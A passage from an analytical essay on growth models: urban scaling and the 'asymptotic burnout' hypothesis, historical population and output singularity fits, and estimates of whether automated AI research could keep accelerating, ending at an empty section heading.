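The networks that Heylighen hoped would become a global brain could also be dangerous. A closely connected civilisation may grow faster and faster, need major innovations ever more often to support its growth, and eventually fail to produce one in time. On this view, it can avoid this failure only by learning to stop growing. The idea comes from research on cities, where the effects of size can be measured.

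### How cities outgrow their resources

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China. They found that many features of a city follow the same simple formula:

Y = Y0·N^γ

N is the city's population, Y is a total such as wages or miles of road, and Y0 is a constant. The city scaling exponent γ shows how fast the total rises with population. Jobs and housing have a γ of about 1, so a city twice the size has twice as many. For roads, cables and petrol stations, γ is about 0.8, because big cities share infrastructure more efficiently. For wages, economic output, patents, serious crime and new AIDS cases, γ is between about 1.1 and 1.3. If γ is 1.2, a city with twice the population produces 2.3 times as much, or 15% more per person.

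The explanation is that people in a large city meet more people and exchange more ideas, an effect Kremer built into his model of world population. Life also moves faster in larger cities, and people walk about 6% faster in a city twice the size. Larger animals, by contrast, live more slowly. An elephant uses less energy per kilogram than a mouse, and its heart beats more slowly.

Bettencourt and his co-authors then asked what this implies for growth. Suppose that each resident costs R a year to maintain and that adding a new one costs E. If a city spends everything left over after maintenance on growing, then

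dN/dt = (Y0·N^γ − R·N)/E

If γ is below 1, maintenance catches up with output and the city stops growing, much as an animal does. If γ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If γ is above 1, a city that starts out large enough to cover its maintenance grows hyperbolically. Once maintenance is small compared with output, the equation becomes the general growth equation with B = γ − 1. Resources run out before the blow-up date, so output falls below what the residents need, and the city stagnates and collapses.

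A major innovation can prevent this by changing the constants in the equation and restarting growth with a later blow-up date. The time before the next crisis is roughly

t = k/N^(γ−1)

where N is the population when the new cycle starts and k is a constant. Larger cities therefore get less time. With γ at 1.2, each doubling of the population shortens the interval by 13%.

Bettencourt and colleagues put the interval at about 50 years for a city of a million people. That matches a γ of 1.1, but their formula gives about six years with a γ of 1.2, so the estimate is very rough. They also found bursts of accelerating growth in New York's history, each shorter than the last, with brief slowdowns in between. The timing fits a γ of 1.09, but the evidence comes from one city and a few bursts.

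### A planet that behaves like one city

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, the planetary scientists Wong and Bartlett (2022) apply this theory to whole civilisations. Cities have a high γ because they bring people into contact, and the internet lets people interact wherever they live. They therefore suggest that a networked world may behave like one enormous city, with a γ above 1 and the same shortening intervals between crises.

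Innovations take time to invent, teach and put into use. If the time between crises becomes shorter than this, the civilisation collapses or falls back to a simpler way of life. Wong and Bartlett call this asymptotic burnout. They don't expect it to kill everyone, and the survivors might build cities again and repeat the process. They also think accidents get bigger as a civilisation gains power. Climate change, nuclear war or widespread, convincing misinformation could delay an innovation when the civilisation most needs it.

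Artificial agents could make the problem worse, because people have limited time and attention for one another, whereas machines could interact almost without limit. Wong and Bartlett find it plausible that this would raise γ, perhaps above 2, but they call the effect speculative and don't estimate it. If every agent interacted with every other and each contact were equally valuable, output would rise with the number of pairs, so γ would be about 2. For γ to exceed 2, the average contact would also have to become more valuable as the network grew.

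Wong and Bartlett call the alternative to burnout a homeostatic awakening, in which a civilisation deliberately gives up unlimited growth for stability. It must understand the danger before burnout arrives and work out how to change in the time that remains. They count the research on cities as part of humanity's awakening, but admit that nobody yet knows how to make the change. Stability might also come by accident, they add, for example if people became so absorbed in virtual worlds that they lost interest in expansion.

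They present all this as a hypothesis and say there is no evidence for it yet. It can be checked by working through the mathematics and by looking more closely at the data on cities.

### How quickly the crises would come

Wong and Bartlett claim that if γ is between 1 and 2, the intervals between crises add up without limit, so a civilisation that met every deadline could last forever. If γ is above 2, the intervals add up to a finite time that no civilisation could outlast. But this claim depends on how much the population grows between resets, and they give no rule for that.

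Suppose that each cycle adds the same number of people, so that the population is 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on times its starting size. The intervals then add up to

k·(1 + 1/2^(γ−1) + 1/3^(γ−1) + 1/4^(γ−1) + …)

with k now the length of the first interval. This sum has no limit if γ − 1 is 1 or less, and a finite limit otherwise. In this case Wong and Bartlett are right.

Now suppose that each cycle multiplies the population by m. Each interval is then a fixed fraction of the one before, and the total is

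k/(1 − m^(−(γ−1)))

This is finite for every γ above 1. If γ is 1.2, the first interval lasts 50 years and the population doubles in each cycle, infinitely many crises fit into about 390 years. The table also uses a first interval of 50 years, and its last column assumes that each cycle adds as many people as there were at the start.

| γ | Growth that makes intervals ten times shorter | Total time if each cycle doubles the population | Total time if each cycle adds the same number |
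|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | about 2×10^14-fold | about 1,060 years | no limit |
| 1.2 | 100,000-fold | about 390 years | no limit |
| 1.5 | 100-fold | about 170 years | no limit |
| 2 | 10-fold | 100 years | no limit |
| 2.5 | 4.6-fold | about 77 years | about 130 years |

Multiplication fits the growth equation better than adding a fixed number of people between innovations. When maintenance is negligible, a city that gets a given share of the way to its blow-up date always multiplies its population by the same factor. With γ at 1.2, a city that innovates halfway to that date has grown 32-fold. It could use the same share of each interval and add only a fixed number of people if each innovation also slowed its growth. So if the model is right and innovations don't slow growth, a γ of 1.2 is already enough to give civilisation a deadline.

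The formula's weak point is that it treats k as constant, although innovations work by changing the constants behind k. With γ at 1.2, the intervals would stop shrinking if each doubling of the population came with an innovation that raised k by 15%. Neither the research on cities nor Wong and Bartlett's paper has a theory of how much an innovation changes k.

A single missed deadline is enough for burnout, so it doesn't require infinitely many crises. If innovations always took five years, a civilisation with a γ of 1.2 would miss a deadline once its population had grown 100,000-fold. This would take about 350 years if the population doubled in each cycle, and more than 600,000 years if each cycle added the same number of people. A human population could hardly grow that much on one planet, but a software population might. With a γ of 2, tenfold growth would be enough.

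However, artificial agents could shorten the time that innovations take. At a γ of 1.2, doubling the population cuts the interval between deadlines by only 13%. If doubling the number of machine researchers cut the time per innovation by more than 13%, the civilisation would find its deadlines easier to meet. Whether it did would depend on how fast ideas get harder to find, which Wong and Bartlett don't include in their argument.

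The singularity also depends on which curve is fitted to the data. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, accept that output proportional to N·log(N) fits most city data about as well as a power law. With the logarithmic curve, growth is a double exponential and has no singularity. They prefer the power law partly because the logarithmic curve makes output vanish in small towns. Fitted to Brazil's metropolitan areas, it implies no murders in places with fewer than about 14,000 people. This objection is reasonable, but burnout depends on what happens at sizes far beyond any existing city, not in small towns. Growth speeds up without limit on either curve, so crises could still outpace innovation.

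### Which measures really rise faster than population

Wong and Bartlett write that cities' total energy use rises faster than their population. The 2007 data give this only limited support. Total electricity use in German cities had a γ of 1.07, or about 5% more per person in a city twice the size. Household electricity use had a γ of 1.00 in Germany and 1.05 in China, and the Chinese estimate was too uncertain to rule out values below 1. Petrol sales in the United States had a γ of 0.79, so people in larger cities bought less petrol each. None of these figures covers a city's total energy use.

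Burnout could happen even if energy use per person never changed, because a population growing toward infinity would need infinite energy. Whether a city turns its surplus into extra people matters more than whether energy use per person changes. Rich countries have low birth rates, and cities can grow by attracting people from elsewhere, which a planet can't do. The growth equation therefore fits an economy of machine workers better than a human one.

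The value of γ also depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2017) cites research on 5,000 French cities in which manufacturing jobs rose faster than population under one official definition of a city and more slowly under another. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Elsa Arcaute and colleagues, 2013) examines how boundaries affect results for income and patents. In their 2013 paper, Bettencourt and colleagues reply that a city should include everyone in the same labour market. They show that treating two separate cities as one moves γ towards 1, while splitting a city can move it either way. Bad boundaries may therefore hide a real effect, but its measured size still depends on where researchers choose to draw them.

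The value of γ also depends on what is measured. For US cities, it is 1.12 for net earnings but about 1.06 for personal income, which includes government payments that move money from richer cities to poorer ones.

### One city over time

The case for burnout depends on how a single civilisation changes as it grows. But the values of γ mostly come from comparing different cities at the same date, which can give very different values from following one city through time.

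Depersin and Barthelemy tested this with traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. The pooled data gave a γ of 1.36, but individual cities behaved differently. In about 30% of them, delays followed a power law as the number of drivers rose, with an average exponent of 2.46. Another 40% switched abruptly from one pattern to another. In Birmingham, delay per driver rose steeply until 1998 and then barely changed while the number of drivers kept growing.

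Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, found a similar mismatch in how much land cities cover. Each city's area had grown roughly in proportion to its population, but γ across the 19 cities was between about 0.5 and 0.7. The low exponent came from differences in density between cities, not from cities becoming denser as they grew.

For total wages in 363 US metropolitan areas, the exponent γ was about 1.13 across cities and averaged between 4 and 5 within individual cities over time. The higher figure doesn't measure the effect of extra residents alone, because wages also rise for reasons unrelated to a city's size, such as new technology. If a city's population grew by 20% while its total wages tripled, γ would be about 6 even if population growth had caused almost none of the rise.

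Swedish data provide better evidence of a real effect. *Scaling trajectories of cities* reports that when a city's population doubled over time, average wages rose by about 9.4%, compared with a difference of 3.9% between cities of different sizes. The result was less reliable for areas with fewer than 75,000 people. *On the relation between transversal and longitudinal scaling in cities* reports that γ for economic output across Brazilian cities stayed above 1 from 1998 to 2014. Larger cities probably make people more productive, but that doesn't provide a value of γ for the whole world, because we have no other planets to compare it with.

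### Ten futures and how often they collapse

Another approach is to describe possible societies and simulate what happens to them. Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues developed ten such scenarios for the next thousand years in the first *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* paper (2025). They combined different answers to questions such as whether resources are scarce, who rules and how hierarchical society is, and removed the combinations that made no sense. Civilisation is stable without growth in three scenarios, has collapsed into a stable state in two, alternates between growth and collapse in one, and keeps growing in four. In only one scenario does it grow fast enough to lead to expansion between the stars.

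These numbers aren't probabilities. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assigned no likelihood to any scenario, and they left out human extinction by design.

The 200-run simulations mentioned earlier come from a 2026 follow-up by Celia Blanco and colleagues, also called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes. After a dormant period, it recovers part of its original stock and starts again. The table lists the main assumptions alongside the average number of collapses in a thousand years.

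| Scenario | Years until resources first run out | Yearly chance of disaster | Average collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 333 | 0.3% | nearly 10 |
| Restoration | 267 | 0.1% | 7.5 |
| Living with the Land | 240 | none | 6.6 |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| Ouroboros | 615 | none | about 2 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 692 | none | about 1.5 |
| Wild West | 467 | 0.1% | at least 1 in every run |
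| Transhumanism | 25,000 | 0.05% | none in about two-thirds of runs |
| Golden Age, Out of Eden | never | none | 0 |

Simple arithmetic reproduces much of this. Living with the Land starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and recovers a tenth of its original stock, which lasts 24 years. Repeating that cycle gives seven collapses in a thousand years, with the civilisation active 38% of the time. The simulations give 6.6 collapses and the same 38%.

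Some of the model's assumptions are odd. Living with the Land is supposed to be a low-impact society, but it uses resources faster than any of the others. Resources also never grow back while a civilisation is active, so the model can't represent a society that lives on a renewable supply. Any society that uses resources must eventually collapse, and only a scenario with resource use set to zero can be permanently stable.

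The simulations also do not test the burnout hypothesis, because technology in them grows by a fixed amount each year and has no effect on resources or disasters. In Wong and Bartlett's account, growth causes the crises. Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that technology and resources should affect each other.

The simulations are more useful for comparing ways to make a given society last. In most scenarios that collapsed, the outcome depended mainly on how fast the society used resources and how much it recovered after a collapse. The Sword of Damocles scenario was the exception, because random disasters caused most of its collapses. Blanco and colleagues therefore recommend preserving seeds and practical knowledge as well as reducing the risk of disaster. This advice also follows largely from the structure of the model, but it doesn't depend on knowing which future is most likely.

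### Choosing to stop

Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum argued in 2009 that exponential expansion is very unlikely to be sustainable, so advanced societies may stabilise or collapse before they spread across the galaxy. They offered this as a reason why we see no other civilisations. If Karnofsky is right that growth must end within some thousands of years, a society can either stop early, with resources in reserve, or continue until something runs out. A society that stopped early could stay rich, and could keep making discoveries if these didn't require ever more people or energy.

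Wong and Bartlett give examples of people recognising a danger and pulling back. Governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, the number of nuclear warheads fell from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and a moratorium on whaling helped humpback whales recover. These cases show that countries can cooperate against a specific threat, but they are weak evidence that countries would give up growth, because the world economy grew throughout. The ozone case may even be an example of innovation postponing a crisis, since industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals. Wong and Bartlett also mention Bhutan, whose government aims for "Gross National Happiness" instead of output, but they accept that it may be a special case.

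The ecologist Salvador Pueyo thinks superintelligence greatly strengthens the case for ending growth. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), he imagines an economy in which AI serves its owners exactly as intended and governments hardly interfere with markets. Firms grow mainly by reinvesting what remains of their output after wages, payments to owners, replacement of worn-out equipment, and taxes. Competition therefore favours firms that keep these payments low.

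AI would let firms take this to an extreme. They could replace senior managers with machines and either push wages down to what workers need to survive or do without workers. Even the owners might lose out, because a firm that paid them nothing could reinvest more and outgrow its rivals. Firms would then produce mostly for other firms, and the economy would keep growing without benefiting anyone. People could go hungry in a huge economy if machines outbid them for land and energy.

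Pueyo draws some hope from this. Rich and powerful people can often protect themselves from pollution or poverty, but they couldn't protect themselves from being replaced, so they have a selfish reason to support change. He proposes degrowth, a planned move to a smaller economy that values cooperation and having enough. Governments and customers would favour firms that pay well and use few resources, so that competition rewarded them instead of the fastest-growing firms. He admits that global competition makes such reforms difficult, and that they would have to come before AI made the existing system irreversible.

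His theory of competition also explains why a steady state would be hard to maintain. Suppose 99.9% of the world economy stops growing and the rest continues. At 2% a year, the growing part would overtake the other 99.9% in about 350 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would take 26 years. Degrowth would therefore fail if it changed the rules in most countries but left one free to keep expanding.

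The majority could refuse to sell the growing group land, energy or materials. That might work on a planet where every useful place already has an owner, but would be much harder if the group could reach unclaimed resources in space. Burnout might not stop the group in time either. With γ at 1.2, growing a thousandfold would shorten the interval between its crises only from 50 years to about 13, and by then it would already be as large as the rest of the world combined. A lasting steady state would therefore need either almost universal agreement or an authority strong enough to stop anyone who kept growing.

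## Does the record of past growth point to a singularity?

Runaway growth and burnout both depend on the idea that growth speeds up as a civilisation gets bigger. The main evidence for this comes from cities and from world history. Economists have estimates of world population and output going back to 10,000 BC and, much more speculatively, a million years.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

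In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They supposed that growth speeds up as population rises, because people communicate and cooperate. Their best fit was

N = 1.79×10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent B of about 1. The curve typically missed their estimates by about 7%, and it reached infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was a joke. As Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

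The table compares the curve with later estimates. Those up to 1998 come from Kremer's population series, as summarised by DeLong (1998), and the last comes from the United Nations (2024).

| Year | Curve | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 684 million | 720 million |
| 1850 | 1.1 billion | 1.2 billion |
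| 1950 | 2.4 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 1998 | 6.4 billion | 6 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

From 1750 to 1998, the curve is never off by much more than 10%. For the year 1, it gives little more than half of Kremer's figure, which shows how much estimates of ancient populations can differ.

At first, population grew even faster than forecast. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still above the forecast in 1994, about halfway to the date. By 1998 it had fallen below, and the gap then widened very quickly. When the date arrived, there were about 8.3 billion people.

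The forecast extended a record of almost 2,000 years by only 68 years, but a hyperbola doubles infinitely many times in its last stretch, so a small change in the fit can move the predicted date a long way. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, reports that a curve reaching infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

Von Foerster and his co-authors didn't expect the population to actually become infinite. They wanted governments to control it with a "peoplo-stat", which would keep the average family to a little over two children. No government built a global one. Even so, the average number of children per woman fell from about four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag*.

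### Is growth proportional to population?

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) extended the record back to a million years BC and found that, for most of history, it fit his theory that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other, and found that those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. This comparison tests the effect of size directly, without relying on the shape of one curve, but there were too few such societies to measure the effect precisely.

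Kremer's theory can be tested against his own population figures, which *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) also used. If the growth rate is proportional to population, the growth rate divided by population should stay roughly constant. The table shows this ratio for ten periods, using the geometric mean of the population at the start and end of each.

| Period | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
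|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1750 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1750–1850 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1850–1950 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 1950–1998 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1998–2024 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

From the year 1 to 1998, the growth rate rose about 40-fold while the last column stayed between 0.2% and 0.5%, which strongly supports Kremer's rule. But the column's ancient figures are several times higher, so the rule can't describe the whole period since the start of farming. A value of B below 1 would fit better, because growth would then rise less steeply with population. Since 1998 the growth rate has fallen while population has kept rising, which no positive value of B can explain.

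### A growth curve with random shocks

Roodman estimated B for gross world product and calculated how certain the estimate is. His paper is dated June 2020 and its data end in 2019, though he posted it on the preprint server arXiv only in 2026. To estimate early output, he multiplied population by income per person, which he assumed to be $400 a year in 10,000 BC, about enough to survive on.

Most earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated each gap between the curve and the data as a separate error. But a shock can have lasting effects. If a plague delays an invention by a century, it also delays everything that people would have built on that invention. Roodman therefore put the shocks into the growth equation itself. Roughly,

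growth rate = s·y^B + δ + random shock

where δ is a constant gain or loss, such as wear and tear. Because shocks arrive continuously and affect all later growth, the equation describes many possible histories. Given the size of the economy at one date, it assigns probabilities to every possible size at the next. Roodman then looked for the values that made the actual sequence of sizes most probable.

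His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That is 11 standard errors above zero, the value that would mean constant exponential growth. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite by 2047 in half of the simulations. Under the model, output is almost certain to explode eventually.

The median date doesn't depend much on the earliest data. Published error margins for population estimates are about 100% in 10,000 BC, 75% in the year 1 and 25% in 1700. When Roodman raised or lowered the figures by roughly these margins, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The economy has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BC, so even a large error at the start makes little difference to the overall acceleration. But Roodman moved all the figures in the same direction. If some were too high and others too low, the errors could create a false acceleration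 between two periods or hide a real one.

A more serious problem is that the model errs in the same direction for long periods. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of an economy as large as that of 1820. One such miss could be chance, but growth stayed faster than the model predicted through the first century of the industrial revolution and has been slower than predicted since 1960. Independent random shocks shouldn't produce such long runs of similar errors, so the model probably leaves out something important about both periods.

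The recent slowdown also makes 2047 look too early. In the general growth equation, the time left before the blow-up is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. A date of 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the economy had just taken 19 years to double, growing about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same B gives a blow-up around 2069. Roodman's model can't make this correction because it bases its forecast only on the economy's size, not on its recent growth rate.

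### How much of the record is guesswork

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) argues that the data are too poor to show a long acceleration. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. If researchers filled gaps in such estimates by assuming a particular pattern of growth, a statistical test may simply recover that assumption.

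The early evidence that growth accelerated is fragile. By Kremer's numbers, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, which is well within the margin of error, the first rate would rise to 0.042% and the second would fall to 0.034%, meaning that growth slowed down.

Estimates of income are no more reliable. DeLong inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he found in data from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He estimated that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453.

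Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates. These often show separate bursts of growth, which are hard to reconcile with one smooth law. He concludes that growth clearly accelerated in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that a one-off change explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend going back to the first farmers. One commenter on his post doubted the radiocarbon evidence too, because when people change how they live, they also change what datable material they leave behind.

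Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether B equals 1. Kremer's rule may well fit poorly, he argued, but any B above zero produces a singularity if growth follows the equation. That is true, but a small B can put the singularity too far in the future to matter. The reply also doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable or show that one value of B has applied throughout history.

The two men disagree less than their papers suggest. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, as in Hanson's growth modes, and thinks there is a significant chance that all of them are over. His remaining objection is that nobody has a simple theory that produces such episodes. The commenter adds that a smooth acceleration needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate growth rates, and that it fits the data since 1500 much better. Those are the best data available,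 but they cover only one great acceleration, and a transition that took four centuries could look very much like part of a longer hyperbola.

### A different law after 1700

Yakovenko, a physicist, found that one curve can't describe population both before and after about 1700. In his model,

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where T and C are constants. While the population N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. Up to about 1700, the best fit has a singularity in the year 3130. From then until 2000, the singularity is in 2030, and each extra billion people adds about four times as much to the growth rate as before. If the older law had continued, there would be only about 0.8 billion people today.

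Yakovenko attributes the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population. This fits his explanation but is weak evidence for it, because many other things grew over the same period. His curve for the period before 1700 also relies on the kind of early estimates that Garfinkel distrusts. Even so, his result counts against using the whole record to forecast a date, because if the growth law changed once, it could change again.

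It did change again, by his own account. After 2000, population fell below the second curve as well. Yakovenko therefore replaced the singularity with a smooth peak:

N = C/√((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Far from 2030, this formula gives almost the same values as the hyperbola. Near 2030, the constant 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, and population peaks at 8.23 billion. The formula is symmetrical about 2030, so population then falls as quickly as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062.

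That peak already looks too low. The UN estimated the population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and puts it at about 8.3 billion now, four years before the predicted peak. Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, so on his data the population may only just have passed his limit. But it is still growing, partly because large generations born when families were bigger are now having children, as Rhein-Zeitung reports.

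The United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly, to 10.2 billion by 2100. Yakovenko replies that the UN keeps moving its forecast peak earlier, and that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of history. He is right about the direction of the revisions, since the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from an estimate of about 30% a decade earlier. But he chose his formula to avoid an infinity, and it includes no information on births, deaths or the ages of living people, so it gives little reason to expect a peak in 2030 or a rapid fall afterwards.

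### How the loop broke, and how AI could restore it

Falling birth rates are the most likely reason that population stopped growing hyperbolically. Extra output no longer led to more births, so it produced fewer new researchers, and this broke the feedback loop from output to people to ideas.

Roodman shows that if population, capital and technology all depend on output, an economy almost never settles into constant growth, but either shrinks or explodes. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that something, such as population, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. One explanation for why growth has looked fairly steady in the modern period is that output stopped feeding back into one of these inputs.

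Jones's 1995 equation can show how strong the old loop was. Suppose that output is A·L^(1−θ), where A is technology, L is the population and θ is the share of income that goes to land. Suppose also that population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, and that a fixed share of people do research. Population then grows at a rate proportional to L^B, with

B = λ − β·θ

If ideas never get harder to find, β is zero, and with λ = 1 this makes B equal to 1, which is Kremer's rule. If land receives a third of income, Roodman's estimate of B = 0.55 requires a β of about 1.35. With the same land share, the modern value from Bloom and colleagues' work, β = 3, makes B zero, so growth wouldn't accelerate at all. This may help to explain another of Garfinkel's findings, that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its main numbers comes from recent data.

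If population stops growing in the 2080s, as the UN expects, technology's growth rate will eventually fall towards zero unless the share of people who are researchers keeps rising.

Human-level AI could restore the loop because output could pay for machines that do research. Machines would take the place of people in the equation, so output would be A·K^(1−θ), where K is the stock of capital. θ is now the share of income that goes to land, minerals and anything else that machines can't produce. If machines do all the work and a fixed share of output pays for research, capital eventually grows hyperbolically with

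B = (λ − β·θ)/(1 + β − λ)

as long as λ is larger than β·θ and smaller than 1 + β. With θ = 0, this is the formula given earlier for the combined loop of capital and research. The upper part is the same as in the old loop, so both loops accelerate only if λ is larger than β·θ. With λ = 1 and β = 3, an economy of machines would have a singularity only if fixed inputs received less than a third of income. If they received a tenth, the share that Roodman gives natural resources in an example, B would be about 0.23.

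This is a better argument from history than extending the curve, because it doesn't assume the slowdown since 1960 is a temporary accident, and it gives a reason why growth might accelerate again. It also explains why a population peak wouldn't rule out explosive growth, since machines could multiply while the number of people fell.

But the argument still depends on new ideas having driven much of the earlier acceleration. After reading about the history of agriculture, Garfinkel thinks Kremer's model probably exaggerates the role of innovation before modern times. If population grew mainly because people spread known crops and methods to new places, the early record is weak evidence that more minds bring faster progress. The case for a restored loop would then rest mostly on modern research.

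### What better data could settle

Better estimates of ancient populations could show whether growth was already speeding up before the industrial revolution. The case for a long acceleration would be much stronger if growth rose gradually from the early farming period to a clearly faster rate between 1000 and 1700. If it mostly fluctuated around the same low rate, a one-off change would be more likely.

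Separate histories for different regions would help even more, because they would provide several tests instead of one. Roodman considered this but found the data too poor. The records for Africa and for the Americas before European contact were too short and uncertain, and Eurasia had so large a share of the world's people that its record was almost the same as the world's.

Even a perfect record of past growth couldn't show whether growth leads to a singularity. In 1988, the economist Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology reinforce each other and growth can speed up forever, but output stays finite at every date. Kremer based his own model on Lee's and changed the form of the equations, which made a singularity possible. Two such models can behave almost identically at the sizes civilisation has reached so far but predict very different futures.

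A long acceleration could also end in collapse. In one of Roodman's simulations, an economy stays almost still for thousands of years and then grows explosively. He ran it again with natural resources that production uses up and that renew only slowly. The takeoff came about a thousand years earlier, but resources then ran down so fast that output fell to zero. People living through either takeoff would have seen growth speeding up, and they couldn't have told from past output alone which ending to expect.

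The historical record also includes no economy that could produce researchers without raising children. To find out how strong a restored loop would be, economists need evidence from research that machines have begun to do.

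## Can automated research keep accelerating?

Machines have only recently begun to do a large share of AI research, so most estimates of the feedback loop come from years when people did nearly all the work. These are estimates of the returns ratio r, which must be above 1 for fully automated research to keep accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware.

### What past research implies about r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates r at 0.83 from the history of computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, automated research would slow down, but the error leaves roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true r is above 1.

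Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, studied AI itself. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers in a field, and compared it with how quickly the computing power needed to train a model fell. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. In a third field, the 90% range was 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which give their r of about 1.39.

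The table also includes an estimate by Tadepalli and a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, though the ranges aren't all defined the same way.

| Estimate | Based on | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
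| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the computing power needed to run AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Tadepalli estimated that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these figures, r, is 1.07. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of efficiency growth that run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in staff, r would range from about 0.5 to 2.7.

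The λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, when duplicated work should keep that figure at 2 or less. A measurement error is more likely than researchers inspiring each other that much. Growth in hardware may account for some of the progress, and a count of authors in one field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the field borrows. If their numbers grew faster than the field's own, research effort rose faster than the count did, and the true r is lower.

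Suppose λ is really 1. If r is still 1.39, β must be 0.72, and each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 21% instead of 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes after about 26 months instead of 19. But if β stays at 1.01, r drops to 0.99 and there is no explosion.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better use of software tools. They also don't account for the possibility that AI researchers will become better as well as more numerous.

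### Efficiency and capability together

An r above 1 is enough to keep research accelerating only if AI can do every research task. Until then, in Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) must both improve fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated AI capability using tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure the longest tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. From the lengths of 96 software and research tasks in the tests, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. He counted only the 46% of the growth in task length that comes from better software, because the rest comes from more hardware.

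Efficiency and capability each need a return above 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he varied the inputs within plausible ranges, both were fast enough in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

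The pace of efficiency improvements matters most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvements produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The capability estimate looks safer, but it assumes real research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, which allows for more very long tasks, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work.

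### How long each round takes

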